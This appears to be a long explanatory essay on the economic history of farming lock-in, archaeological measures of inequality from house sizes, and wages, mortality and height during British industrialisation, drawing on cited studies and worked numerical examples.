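States also cannot explain why most farmers kept farming. Scott describes the states of 2000 BC as "tiny nodes of power" in a world of about 25 million people, according to The Human Journey's *Against the Grain*. Laws against flight show that rulers feared losing workers, but many runaways may have wanted to escape taxes or slavery and farm somewhere else. Scott suggests that the collapse of early states may have improved people's lives, according to LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017).

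### How farming became hard to leave

Lock-in is a state in which going back has become impossible or too difficult, even if most people would prefer it. Farmers probably became locked in by stages.

At first, people who grew a few crops could drop them after a bad year, because they still foraged for most of their food. Settled life then brought more births, and the population grew beyond what wild food could support. If foraging took 60 square kilometres for every five people, the residents of Çatalhöyük would have needed 42,000 square kilometres, about the area of the Netherlands, even at the lower population estimate of 3,500. Rich fishing grounds could support denser populations, but few farming regions had them. Once a population had grown this much, most people could not return to foraging unless many died or moved away.

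People also lost skills. Hunting and fishing can take years to learn, and children who spent those years in the fields had less to teach their own children. Scott compares this "deskilling" to the change from a craftsman's workshop to a textile mill.

A single family might have wanted to give up farming, but its neighbours' fields covered much of the land and wild animals had become scarce. Foragers also get through bad days by sharing food with others who had better luck. A family that left alone would have lost the protection of a granary without gaining anyone to share with. In Bowles and Choi's model, sharing and private property are both stable customs, so a return to foraging would require many people to change at once.

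Farming could become permanent without any generation deciding that it should. For sensible reasons, each generation could have more children, clear another field or hunt less, and so leave its descendants with fewer alternatives to farming.

### Groups that gave up farming

Some people took up farming and then stopped. At Ohalo II, a site in the Levant, settled foragers cultivated wild cereals about 23,000 years ago, using stone tools to harvest and grind them. They apparently gave it up, and archaeologists have found nothing comparable in the area from the next 8,000 years. Bowles and Choi also mention brief farming by the Natufians, some 15,000 to 13,000 years ago, and a short-lived domestication of Barbary sheep in the Libyan Sahara.

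These cases are evidence against the idea that planting inevitably led to farming. They are weaker evidence on whether lock-in could be reversed, because these people had never depended mainly on farming and still knew how to forage. *Spread of the cycles* mentions later returns from farming to foraging and treats the shift to farming as reversible in its early stages.

Partial returns to foraging may have been more common than full ones. Agta households often move between camps that farm to different degrees, so a family can probably farm less while there is still forest to use and people who know how to use it. A fall in population could also free land, as when forest spread over abandoned fields in the Paris Basin. But after two thousand years of farming there, the survivors would probably have lacked many of the skills needed to live off the forest.

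### What the choice to farm reveals

If people chose to farm when they could have kept foraging, they probably expected some benefit, perhaps a safer winter, food they could store or fewer long walks with small children. This is a reason not to treat shorter skeletons as proof that the first farmers made a mistake. In Matranga's model, people eat less after settling but are still better off by their own standards.

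The choice to start planting is much weaker evidence that people preferred farming as a whole way of life. Someone who planted one plot only needed to think it better than the least rewarding part of foraging. The people who decided to farm may also not have done most of the extra work. Among the Agta, the loss of leisure falls mainly on women, and a household can take up farm work without every member preferring it.

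Choices also depend on what others have already done. In the two-group game, a group whose neighbour farms gets 7 if it farms too and 5 if it keeps foraging, so it farms, even though it had 10 when both groups foraged. Its choice shows that farming was better than being pushed off its land, but not that farming had improved its life.

It is just as hard to tell why some foragers did not take up farming. Those in Australia and California may have preferred their way of life, or they may have lacked customs that let whoever planted a crop keep the harvest.

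People born later into crowded farming villages mostly had no choice about farming. Foragers who lost their land to farmers had not chosen it either.

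## How inequality grew, long after farming began

House remains from several continents suggest that large differences in wealth usually took more than a thousand years to develop after people in a region began to farm. If farming itself created rich and poor, as Diamond believed, these differences should have appeared much sooner.

### Calculating inequality from floor plans

The Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person or household has everything. Archaeologists can calculate it from the floor areas of houses that people used at about the same time:

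G = sum of the differences between all pairs of houses / ((n − 1) × total floor area)

where n is the number of houses.

Suppose a village has five houses, of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 square metres. Of the ten possible pairs, four differ by 10, three by 20, two by 30 and one by 40, so the differences add up to 200. The total floor area is also 200, so G is 200 / (4 × 200), or 0.25. If the largest house grows to 110 square metres, the differences add up to 400 and the total area is 250, so G rises to 0.40.

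The four smaller houses haven't changed, so a higher Gini coefficient doesn't prove that poorer households lost anything. Doubling the size of every house would leave the coefficient the same.

House size is an imperfect guide to wealth. A large house may hold a large family, and a rich household may own several houses or keep its wealth in livestock. In *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) examined what house size measured before industrialisation. When one settlement had twice as many houses as another, its average house was about 11% larger. This is close to the rise in income per person of about 12% that models of cities predict when population doubles, so house size seems to track income.

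Storage space grew more slowly than the houses, probably because richer households exchanged surplus food for valuables or for favours owed to them. Ortman and colleagues conclude that house sizes reflect differences in income reasonably well but understate differences in wealth.

### A delay of more than a thousand years

The largest collection of such data comes from the Global Dynamics of Inequality (GINI) project. In *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) analysed 47,019 houses at 1,173 sites, each with at least five houses from roughly the same time. They dated each site in years before or after farming became common in the area, to compare regions where farming began at very different times.

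| Years since farming became common | Sites | Average Gini | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or no farming | 121 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0 to 1,500 | 367 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 | 335 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 | 241 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| More than 4,500 | 103 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

The average changed little in the first 1,500 years, or 60 generations, and then rose clearly. But each row covers a different mix of places. About two-thirds of the sites in the fourth row are in Britain, and none in the last row are in the Americas, so the table can't show how inequality developed in any one region. The delay before inequality rose was somewhat shorter in Asia and longer in Europe, where early farmers often founded new villages instead of crowding into old ones.

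In small settlements that stood alone, the Gini coefficient stayed near 0.25 whether or not residents farmed. Nearly all the increase in inequality took place in settlements that belonged to a hierarchy, in which villages were linked to larger towns or cities. On average, the settlements at the top of a hierarchy had a coefficient about 0.10 higher than those at the bottom, and the gap tended to widen over time.

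Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025), in *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, used the project's data to compare inequality in the 2,000 years before and after crops, herding and draught animals each became common. For each development, they estimated a range with a 90% probability of containing the true effect on inequality. Every range included zero, both worldwide and in each of nine regions.

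The ranges for southwest Asia and Cyprus included zero and were narrow, which is good evidence that typical inequality changed little there. Those for the Andes also included zero but were wide because there were few sites, so a substantial change remains possible. Worldwide, the estimate for crops leaned towards a small increase, while those for herding and draught animals leaned towards a decrease.

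The study's title is therefore a little too strong. Most regions had a typical Gini coefficient between 0.2 and 0.3, which means inequality was low but not absent, and the results don't rule out a modest rise. They are consistent with the table above, in which the average at first rises only from 0.22 to 0.25.

### How scarce land could make some households rich

Kohler and colleagues think inequality came late because land took a long time to become scarce. The population had to grow until people were using most of the good land. One model they discuss, by the economists Dow and Reed, explains why scarcity would benefit whoever controlled the best fields.

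Suppose, with invented numbers, that one worker can produce 10 units of food on the best land, 7 on average land and 5 on poor land. The table shows what happens as the better land fills up.

| Best land still free | Income of a worker without land | What an owner of the best land keeps per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 7 | 3 |
| Poor | 5 | 5 |

While the best land is free, anyone can earn 10 units by farming it. Nobody will work for a landowner for less, so owning a field brings no extra income. Once only average land is free, a landless worker can earn only 7 units alone, so an owner of the best land can hire that worker for 7 and keep 3. When only poor land is free, the worker's income falls to 5, half the original amount, even though each field produces as much as before. Ownership of AI capital could have a similar effect if AI made human labour less valuable.

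Land can also pass from parents to children more easily than strength, skill or friendships can. Inheritance lets differences build up, even if they start with luck. Suppose a household's wealth grows by half in a lucky generation and falls by a third in an unlucky one. If two families start with equal wealth, and one is lucky for five generations while the other is unlucky, the first will end up with about 58 times as much as the second.

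Sharing normally reduces such gaps, but farming and the growth of towns may have weakened it. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* describes an argument by Bowles and Fochesato that storable crops let successful households rely less on help from their neighbours. Kohler and colleagues add that people who moved to larger towns left behind the neighbours they had exchanged help with. Towns at the top of a hierarchy also attracted trade, taxes and tribute, and well-placed households there could gain wealth and influence, for example by settling others' disputes.

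The worldwide data support parts of this account. Inequality was higher where land was scarcer and where a settlement ranked higher in a larger hierarchy of settlements. But the statistical model explains only about a third of the variation between sites, and it can't establish whether hierarchies produced inequality or inequality helped produce them. Kohler and colleagues describe their approach as exploratory.

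Economic growth did not always make societies more unequal. Ortman and colleagues found several periods in which houses became larger on average while inequality fell, including Archaic Greece and the Late Preclassic period of the Maya. Some new technologies may also have reduced inequality. In Kohler and colleagues' worldwide model, horse riding was associated with more inequality, but iron smelting was associated with less. Ordinary farmers may have been able to afford iron tools, and cheap iron weapons may have given them bargaining power because rulers needed farmers as soldiers.

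### Farming short of workers and farming short of land

Farming is labour-limited when the number of workers limits the harvest, and land-limited when the amount of good land does. Extra land is of little use to a family that can't work it, but in land-limited farming, whoever has more land can produce more. In *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*, Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues (2025) classified the GINI project's sites this way, using plant remains, animal bones, traces of terraces and irrigation, and written records.

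The table gives average Gini coefficients for the world and for the regions with more than 15 sites of each type.

| Region | Labour-limited sites | Average Gini | Land-limited sites | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 734 | 0.239 | 442 | 0.394 |
| Asia | 212 | 0.247 | 53 | 0.417 |
| Europe | 191 | 0.237 | 194 | 0.349 |
| South America | 35 | 0.239 | 19 | 0.488 |

Labour-limited sites stayed near 0.25 however long people in the area had farmed. This is strong evidence that time alone didn't make farming societies unequal.

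Draught animals could make land the scarce resource instead of labour. With a team of oxen, one household can plough far more land than it could dig by hand, so it gains more from acquiring extra fields. It needs many extra workers only at harvest. Oxen are also valuable property that a family can pass on or lend. In Bronze Age Mesopotamia, elite households lent oxen to sharecroppers, who gave part of their harvest in return for the use of land.

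The Americas had no animals that could pull a plough. Land-limited farming there depended on terraces, drained fields and irrigation, which took much human labour to build. The Inka state forcibly moved people to do this work. Inequality in the Americas rose, then fell as labour-limited farming returned in some places, while inequality in the eastern hemisphere kept rising on average. Bogaard and colleagues infer that land-limited farming lasted longer where it used draught animals.

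Kerig and colleagues found no clear rise in inequality after draught animals became common, and suggest that the animals may even have reduced it. When land was plentiful, a farm was often as large as one team of oxen could work, so farms tended to be similar in size. These findings make sense if draught animals increased inequality mainly once land had become scarce.

The gap between 0.239 and 0.394 may have causes besides scarce land. Bogaard and colleagues count slaves and other forced workers as a form of material wealth, like land. An economy that relied heavily on forced labour therefore falls into the land-limited group, so coercion could account for part of the difference. The two groups also overlap considerably. Even among land-limited sites, the size of houses and settlements explains only about 30% of the variation in inequality.

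### Unequal storerooms at Çatalhöyük

Most houses at Çatalhöyük, a crowded farming town in central Turkey, had neighbours' walls on all four sides, so a prosperous family could rarely build a bigger one. Twiss, Bogaard and colleagues (2024), in *But some were more equal than others*, compared the storage space, tools, decoration and burials in 20 buildings instead of house size.

Within a single neighbourhood, some households could store much more than others. Among eight houses from about 6700 to 6500 BC, the area of storage rooms ranged from zero to 29.5 square metres. The Gini coefficient of these areas is about 0.5, though this isn't directly comparable with the figures for house size.

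Yet every house with at least five plant samples contained cereals, pulses, and fruit or nuts. Chemical traces in bones show that men and women had almost identical diets. Houses with more storage didn't always have more burials or paintings. The house with the largest storeroom had one burial and few paintings, while Building 77 had a below-average storeroom but 39 burials and more paintings than any other house in the study.

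Differences between households seem to have peaked in this middle period and then declined. People deliberately broke some grinding stones and left still-usable ones behind, so they apparently didn't treat them as property to hand down. Grave goods became more evenly distributed while storage and food processing became less evenly distributed, perhaps because residents tried to keep economic differences from turning into permanent ranks.

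The evidence for the decline is thin because all three houses from the late period stood one above another on the same spot. The inequality of the middle period may also be exaggerated. Building 77 contained 12 grinding tools, but neighbours may have brought some of them for a ceremony before the building burned down.

Çatalhöyük had labour-limited farming and no firm evidence of draught animals, so Bogaard and colleagues' account would predict little lasting inequality there.

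### Five thousand years in the Carpathian Basin

The Carpathian Basin, a large plain in and around modern Hungary, is a harder test because people farmed there for thousands of years and eventually had ploughs. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* (Duffy, Wilkes and colleagues, 2025) covers 110 sites from about 6000 to 1000 BC. The average Gini coefficient for house size was 0.210 in the earlier part of this period and 0.202 in the later part. Two small Copper Age settlements reached about 0.6, but inequality on this scale didn't last or spread.

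Duffy and colleagues think several customs kept wealth from building up:

- People buried valuable objects with the dead, so their heirs could not keep them.
- Communities split up, and people could move elsewhere because land was plentiful. The average settlement lasted 398 years in the earlier part of the period and 214 in the later part.
- Communities put spare labour into shared projects. At one Neolithic site, people dug about 29,000 cubic metres of ditches, although there is little sign of a rich class that could have forced them to.

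People's ability to move away would have limited the power of anyone who tried to dominate a village. *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record* is consistent with this. It reports that, across the GINI project's sites, settlements that lasted longer tended to be slightly more unequal.

The evidence is weaker for the later centuries. Only 11 Bronze Age settlements had enough recognisable houses to calculate a Gini coefficient, and few houses survive from between 3800 and 2000 BC. Some later communities probably lived mainly by herding, so differences in herd size would not appear in their houses.

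Graves also suggest that some communities came to accept more inequality than others. The average Gini coefficient for burial goods hardly changed, from 0.73 to 0.75, but the gap between the most and least equal cemeteries grew from 0.02 in the Late Neolithic to 0.26 in the Bronze Age. The averages are high partly because many people had no grave goods.

### What governance could do

Land-limited farming did not always lead to great inequality, and governance may help explain why. Bogaard and colleagues compared collective government, in which many people or groups share power, with more autocratic rule. In western Asia, South Asia, Europe and South America, land-limited sites with collective government were more equal than those without it. But in North America and Mesoamerica, those with collective government were either just as unequal or more so.

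Several large cities with collective government had Gini coefficients below 0.40, including Teotihuacan in Mexico, Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley and classical Athens. The Greek town of Olynthos, part of which followed a planned grid, had a coefficient of only 0.18. Giving families similar plots would limit differences in house size, but not necessarily in other forms of wealth.

Governments could also protect common land or take a larger share from those who had more. Ortman and colleagues found that inequality fell when the smallest houses grew proportionally faster than the largest, but this had no clear effect on how fast houses grew overall. A society could therefore restrain inequality without becoming poorer.

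It is harder to show that governance was the cause. Equality may have helped collective government survive, because power is easier to share when nobody is very rich. Kohler and colleagues also found that more centralised government went with higher inequality in Europe, but with lower inequality worldwide during the first 1,500 years of farming.

### People whom house sizes leave out

Classical Athens had many slaves, so the fairly equal sizes of its houses give a misleading picture of its society. If a village had five houses of the same size, each with a free family and several slaves, its Gini coefficient for house size would be 0. Ortman and colleagues point out that many residents of large houses in the GINI data were servants or workers. Anyone without a durable house might not appear in the data.

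The GINI project tried to record slavery but could not do so consistently enough to analyse it, so its data can't show when slavery began or whether it became common before large differences in house size did. Early states took slaves, but they appeared too late to settle the question. Slavery didn't require farming, since fishing peoples on the northwest coast of North America also kept slaves.

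Inequality between men and women is just as hard to see from house sizes, because they usually lived in the same houses. If men in every household ate better or had more leisure, the Gini coefficient would not change. Bones from parts of Neolithic Europe suggest that boys were favoured, but house sizes could not have revealed this.

Powerful people don't always live in bigger houses. In parts of New Guinea, leaders known as big-men gained influence by collecting pigs and shell valuables and giving them away. In the six New Guinea farming communities that Kerig and colleagues examined, the Gini coefficient for house size averaged only 0.25.

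Gini coefficients calculated within each settlement also leave out inequality between settlements. If every house in one village measured 20 square metres and every house in the next measured 60, each village would have a Gini coefficient of 0. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that combining the houses of a whole region would usually give a higher figure.

Most of these omissions make past societies look more equal than they were. Differences in family size can make them look less equal, so part of the 0.25 typical of small villages may not reflect wealth.

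### How far farming caused inequality

Farming alone wasn't enough to make societies very unequal, at least judging by their houses. People in most regions farmed for more than a thousand years before inequality clearly rose, and those in the Carpathian Basin farmed for several thousand years without a lasting rise.

Inequality did not always require farming. Kohler and colleagues include fishing and foraging settlements on the northwest coast of North America with Gini coefficients as high as 0.38. *Dietary change revealed in kitchen refuse pits from the ancient floors* describes a fishing and foraging village in British Columbia where inequality emerged after the population had peaked and food had become harder to obtain. Some groups may have controlled the best places to fish, hunt and gather. This resembles what happened to farmland, which suggests that inequality depended more on whether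 a few people could control scarce resources than on whether they grew crops.

In the long run, though, farming made such scarcity much more common, because it supported dense populations that depended on particular fields. It is therefore reasonable to say that farming eventually caused inequality in many regions, but this does not describe the first farming villages well. Where early farmers were shorter or ill more often than foragers, infection, diet and frequent births are better explanations than a rich class taking their food. Diamond's claim about an elite fits later farming societies better.

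Greater inequality did not necessarily make the poor worse off than their ancestors. In Asia and Europe, typical houses tended to become larger as inequality grew, so poorer households may have become better off even as they fell further behind the rich. Rents, taxes and forced labour also affected their lives, but these are hard to detect from the floor plans of houses.

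## Industrialisation: a long delay in Britain, quicker gains elsewhere

Records of pay, prices and deaths survive from British industrialisation, so historians can follow ordinary people's lives far more closely than archaeologists can follow those of the first farmers. Most historians agree that British workers gained little before about 1840, but they disagree about whether this was because factory owners took the gains or because there was not much to share.

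### Output grew while wages lagged

Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages, which measure what pay can buy, rose by only 12%. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in an 1845 book. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

The table gives Allen's estimates of average growth, in per cent a year.

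| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

On these figures, average wages kept up with output until 1800 and then stayed flat for 30 years, long enough for a child who started work in 1800 to reach middle age. From the late eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth, labour's share of national income fell from about 60% to about 50%, and the share of profits rose from 20% to more than 40%.

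### Why wages had to wait for capital

Allen's explanation is that the new technology needed a great deal of capital, which Britain took decades to save. Growing industrial towns needed houses and streets as well as machines. Employers couldn't easily make up for missing capital by hiring more people. Allen estimates that if labour had become 10% more expensive relative to capital in 1810, firms would have used only about 2% more capital per worker.

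Suppose a town has 100 workers and £5,000 of capital, or £50 for each worker. A new technology doubles what a worker can produce, but requires £100 of capital per worker. At first the town has enough capital for only 50 workers to use it. The others compete for those places, which holds wages down, and the owners of capital keep most of the gain.

If capital grows by 2% a year, there will be enough for all 100 workers after 35 years, and employers will then have to compete for them. If the number of workers also grows by 1% a year, this takes 70 years.

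In Allen's account, the delay ended because owners reinvested part of their growing profits. Household budgets show that workers on average saved nothing, so he estimated investment from the incomes of landowners and capitalists:

investment / national income = 0.138 × share of rent + 0.196 × share of profits

In 1770, rent and profits each made up about 22% of national income, which gives an investment rate of about 7%. By 1850, rent had fallen to 10.5% and profits had risen to 42%, which gives an investment rate of almost 10%.

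Allen fitted his full model to the income shares for 1770 and 1860, and it also reproduced the timing of the changes between those years. When he removed population growth from the model, wages rose almost in step with output and the pause disappeared. But population growth can't be the whole explanation, because Britain's population grew just as fast after 1860, when real wages rose strongly.

Allen concludes that income had to shift towards owners so that Britain could pay for the new technology. This is true only if nobody else could provide the savings. If the government had taxed high incomes and invested the money, Britain might have built up the same capital with less inequality.

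### Machines that replaced workers

In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) put more weight on the kind of work the machines did and on workers' lack of power. A machine can raise average output per worker while reducing what an employer gains from hiring one more worker.

Suppose a merchant employs ten weavers who each make 10 metres of cloth a week. An eleventh would add another 10 metres. If the merchant replaces the weavers with two people tending power looms that make 150 metres a week, average output rises from 10 metres per worker to 75. But a third person would add little cloth, so the merchant has no reason to pay much for one.

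Automation doesn't always lower wages. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours, and by about 1795 it took 300. Many people who spun at home lost their work, but cheap yarn increased demand for weaving so much that they could become weavers. After about 1850, railways and heavy industry created new work such as repair, design and record-keeping, and wages rose along with profits.

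The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later, he reversed this view in a new chapter of his main book. Acemoglu and Johnson think the distress of the cotton weavers probably influenced him.

They also draw on the historian E. P. Thompson, who argued that factories took away workers' control over their time and weakened their position against employers. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together. Factory owners agreed not to hire people who had left another employer in the area.

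According to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, industrial cities such as Manchester had no seats in Parliament before 1832. The Factory Act of 1833 regulated child labour, and in the 1840s Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept grain expensive. It is hard to tell how much workers' growing power contributed to higher wages, because capital was catching up with technology at about the same time.

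### What happened to the handloom weavers

Handloom weavers, who wove cotton at home, did very well at first. Weaving was easy to learn and cost little to start, and many thousands took it up during the boom that the spinning machines created. But their average weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, while that of cotton factory workers rose from 121 to 124 pence. After adjusting for prices, the handloom weavers had lost more than half their pay and the factory workers about 10%.

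A parliamentary committee later calculated how much food a weaver's weekly income could buy, averaging the amounts for flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The average fell from 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–1825. Weavers also seem to have worked longer, perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, by the 1830s, compared with four days a week during the boom.

These figures are rough. Weavers were paid by the piece, so their incomes varied widely, and those asking Parliament for help had a reason to exaggerate. But witnesses with no sympathy for the weavers described the same collapse.

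Power looms can't explain all of the early fall in pay. By 1815, average pay across the cotton industry had dropped by a quarter, mostly because weavers earned less. Yet Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, compared with 212,000 handloom weavers. The number of handloom weavers had grown by 28,000 since 1806, so competition among them probably lowered their pay before power looms had most of their effect. Britain had 14,150 power looms by 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833.

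How much the weavers lost also depends on the baseline. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, puts their weekly pay at 75 pence in both 1770, before the boom, and 1830, when prices were higher. Machines had raised their pay in between, before different machines helped to bring it back down.

By 1820, a weaver could earn more in a factory, but few factory jobs were available. Handloom weavers outnumbered cotton factory workers until 1833, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*. Factory owners also preferred to staff the new looms with women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily.

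Some weavers also disliked the idea of factory work. At home, a family could work together, talk or sing at the loom and choose when to eat.

Only 43,000 handloom weavers were left by 1850. Someone who was 30 in 1806 would have been 64 in 1840, when average wages were just beginning to rise strongly. Many weavers therefore never shared in the later gains.

### How much of the gap depends on prices

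Crafts argues that the gap between output and wages was smaller than Allen estimated. He corrects the rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 from 46% to 39%, and points out that real wages rose by 18%, not 12%, when calculated with Allen's own price index.

Other researchers find much larger wage gains over the same period. Gregory Clark estimates a rise of 46.5%. Allen thinks Clark's price index is worse than the alternatives, and that wages would show a pause even with that index. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, used the pay of workers hired by the year, and their figures show a rise of 35%. They link long-run growth to an "Industrious Revolution", in which people worked more, so part of the extra income may have come from workers giving up free time.

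Crafts's main objection concerns which prices to use. The consumption wage is pay divided by the price of what workers buy, and it shows how well they can live. The product wage is pay divided by the price of what the country produces, and it shows how much labour costs employers relative to what they sell. The table gives each series in whole numbers, starting at 100 in 1770.

| Year | Output per worker | Consumption wage | Product wage |
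|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 |

The two wages grew apart because factories made goods such as cotton cloth much cheaper, while clothing was only a small part of what workers bought. If a worker's pay stays at 100 pence and the price of British output falls by 10%, the employer must sell 11% more goods to pay the same wage. But if the price of the worker's shopping doesn't change, the worker can't buy any more than before.

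Labour's share of national income depends on the product wage:

labour's share = product wage / output per worker

Crafts estimates that this share was 61% in 1770, 56% in 1800 and 59% in 1840, so it hardly changed overall. The share of profits rose from 17% to 28% over the same period, mostly at the expense of landowners.

However, the consumption wage matters more for workers' welfare. It rose by 27% between 1770 and 1840, while output per worker rose by 44%. Crafts's figures still show a pause in the gains to workers, but they give less reason to blame factory owners for it.

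They also suggest there was little growth to share. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, compared with 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most industries.

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) accepts much of this argument and blames politicians more than machines, because war and tariffs made food expensive. It reports that wages grew no more slowly during Engels' pause than in the half-century before. This comparison depends on the dates chosen. In Crafts's figures, growth in the consumption wage fell from 0.30% a year between 1770 and 1800 to 0.15% a year between 1800 and 1830. Even if wage growth didn't slow, decades of invention had not yet increased it.

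The Economist also notes that the Chartists, who campaigned to give working men the vote, made little progress until wages were rising in the 1840s. Political power may therefore have been partly a result of higher wages as well as a cause.

Averages leave out people who changed occupation. The number of lower-middle-class families grew from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, so new kinds of work were appearing while the weavers were losing theirs.

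### What if Britain had not industrialised?

Comparing British workers in 1820 with those in 1770 doesn't isolate the effect of industrialisation, because the population was also growing fast. In a Malthusian economy, that growth would have lowered wages.

Crafts uses population growth to estimate how far real wages would have fallen in the older economy. Growth rose from 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. The older economy could support growth of a little less than 0.5% a year without real wages falling, and by 1820 there were about 35% more people than that rate would have produced. If each extra 1% of population lowered wages by 0.7%, wages would have fallen by about 25%, or nearer 19% if the effect compounds, whereas they actually rose by about 12%.

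On these figures, real wages in 1820 were roughly 40 to 50% higher than they would have been without industry. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, therefore suggests that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome. Compared with a Britain without industry, typical workers had no loss period in wages, even though their wages hardly rose.

The calculation assumes that the population would have grown as fast without industry. If factory jobs allowed people to marry earlier and have more children, Britain without industry would have had fewer people, and wages would have fallen less than the calculation suggests. The comparison also leaves out longer hours, dangerous work and the effects of living in crowded towns.

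### Death rates in industrial towns

Towns grew much faster than their services. In parts of Manchester, 7,095 people shared 33 toilets, about 215 people to each. Szreter and Mooney's *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (1998) estimated that life expectancy in British towns of more than 100,000 people was only 29 to 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. Szreter and Mooney argued that it had fallen since the 1820s, especially in fast-growing northern towns. In separate work, Szreter blamed local taxpayers who were unwilling to spend money on public health.

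Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, doubts that the fall was so sharp. The estimate for the 1830s relied on records from Glasgow alone, and the estimate for the 1840s relied on records from Liverpool and Manchester. Deaths among young children also rose in the countryside. In Morchard Bishop, a farming parish in Devon, 48 of every 1,000 one-year-olds died before the age of five in 1825–1837. In the wider district around it, the figure was 86 in 1838–1844.

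Davenport thinks a more dangerous form of scarlet fever caused much of this increase. Szreter and Mooney disputed the methods and the role of scarlet fever. In a reply, *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends*, Davenport used their method and still found no dramatic fall in urban life expectancy.

Whether or not towns had become more dangerous for children, they were much more dangerous than the countryside. In central Liverpool, 301 of every 1,000 one-year-olds died before the age of five in 1838–1844, about three and a half times the rate in the rural district around Morchard Bishop. A family that moved to a town for higher wages could therefore be increasing its children's risk of dying.

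Earlier towns had often been as deadly as industrial ones. By 1850, Liverpool and Manchester had infant death rates no higher than those of small market towns a century earlier. Life expectancy in England rose between about 1760 and 1820 and then changed little until the 1870s.

National life expectancy can stay the same while both towns and the countryside become healthier. Suppose it is 40 years in the countryside and 30 in towns, and the share of people in towns rises from 30% to 50%. If life expectancy also rises by two years in both places, the national average stays at 37. People who stay put gain two years, but those who move from the countryside to a town lose eight.

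### Did people become shorter?

Average height seems to have fallen during industrialisation in several countries. In the United States, the decline affected men born between about the 1830s and the 1890s. Researchers have found similar falls in Britain, Sweden and the Habsburg Empire, and most blame disease and poorer food.

Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017) point out in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle* that many of the height records come from armies, which were made up of volunteers in all four countries. As an economy grows, taller men have less reason to enlist because they tend to have better prospects in other jobs.

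Suppose half of a country's men are 174 cm tall and half are 166 cm. If both groups are equally likely to join the army, recruits average 170 cm. If better jobs draw the taller men away until three-quarters of recruits come from the shorter group, recruits average 168 cm, although nobody has become shorter.

Bodenhorn and colleagues compared 21 North American samples covering most of the period from 1830 to 1890. Weighted by sample size, average height fell by only 0.12%, or about 2 mm. In several countries that measured nearly all young men for military service, average height rose during the nineteenth century without a large or lasting fall. In a working paper, Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2015) report that, across more than 150 studies, falling heights appear mainly in samples of people who were not typical of the population.

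*Shrinking in a growing economy is not so puzzling after all* (2018) replies that so many independent samples of men and women could not all be biased in the same direction by coincidence. But economic growth could have caused the same bias in every volunteer army by drawing taller men away, though this explanation is less convincing for samples of women or students. The economist Ariel Zimran tried to correct for selection among American soldiers and still found a decline in height, although Mroz doubts that the correction was accurate.

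Skeletal evidence avoids the bias in military height records, which cover only men who enlisted. Skeletons suggest that Europeans had been getting shorter since the early Middle Ages, long before factories, so it seems doubtful that industrialisation caused a large fall in height. Poor children in the worst towns could still have been stunted even if the national average hardly changed.

### Countries that industrialised later

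Countries that industrialised later could use technology that others had spent decades improving. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but steam made its largest contribution to British productivity about a century later. A country that began to industrialise in the 1880s could start with much better engines, as well as railways and steamships.

The Economist cites research by Robert Gordon which found that, since 1300, income per head in the world's leading economy had never grown by more than about 2.5% a year. Countries that grew faster were catching up with a richer one. Before 1830, British output per worker grew by a little less than 0.4% a year. At that rate, output per worker takes at least 175 years to double. At 2.5% a year it takes 28 years, and at a catch-up rate of 5% it takes 14. With growth that fast, workers who lose a job in their twenties could benefit from the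 new economy before they are old, if wages rise with output.

Japan offers some evidence that ordinary people gained sooner. According to Bodenhorn and colleagues, the average height of Japanese conscripts rose without a large reversal. This suggests that childhood conditions were improving overall, but it doesn't show how quickly wages rose or how factory workers lived. Conscripts' heights also rose in France, Italy and the Netherlands, all of which industrialised after Britain. A shorter delay in later industrialisers is plausible, but height alone doesn't prove it.

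Under Allen's mechanism, a later industrialiser might also gain by borrowing from richer countries instead of waiting for its own factory owners to save enough. Borrowing would shorten the delay only if the money went into productive investment and the country could repay it.

### Why vaccination helped sooner than factories

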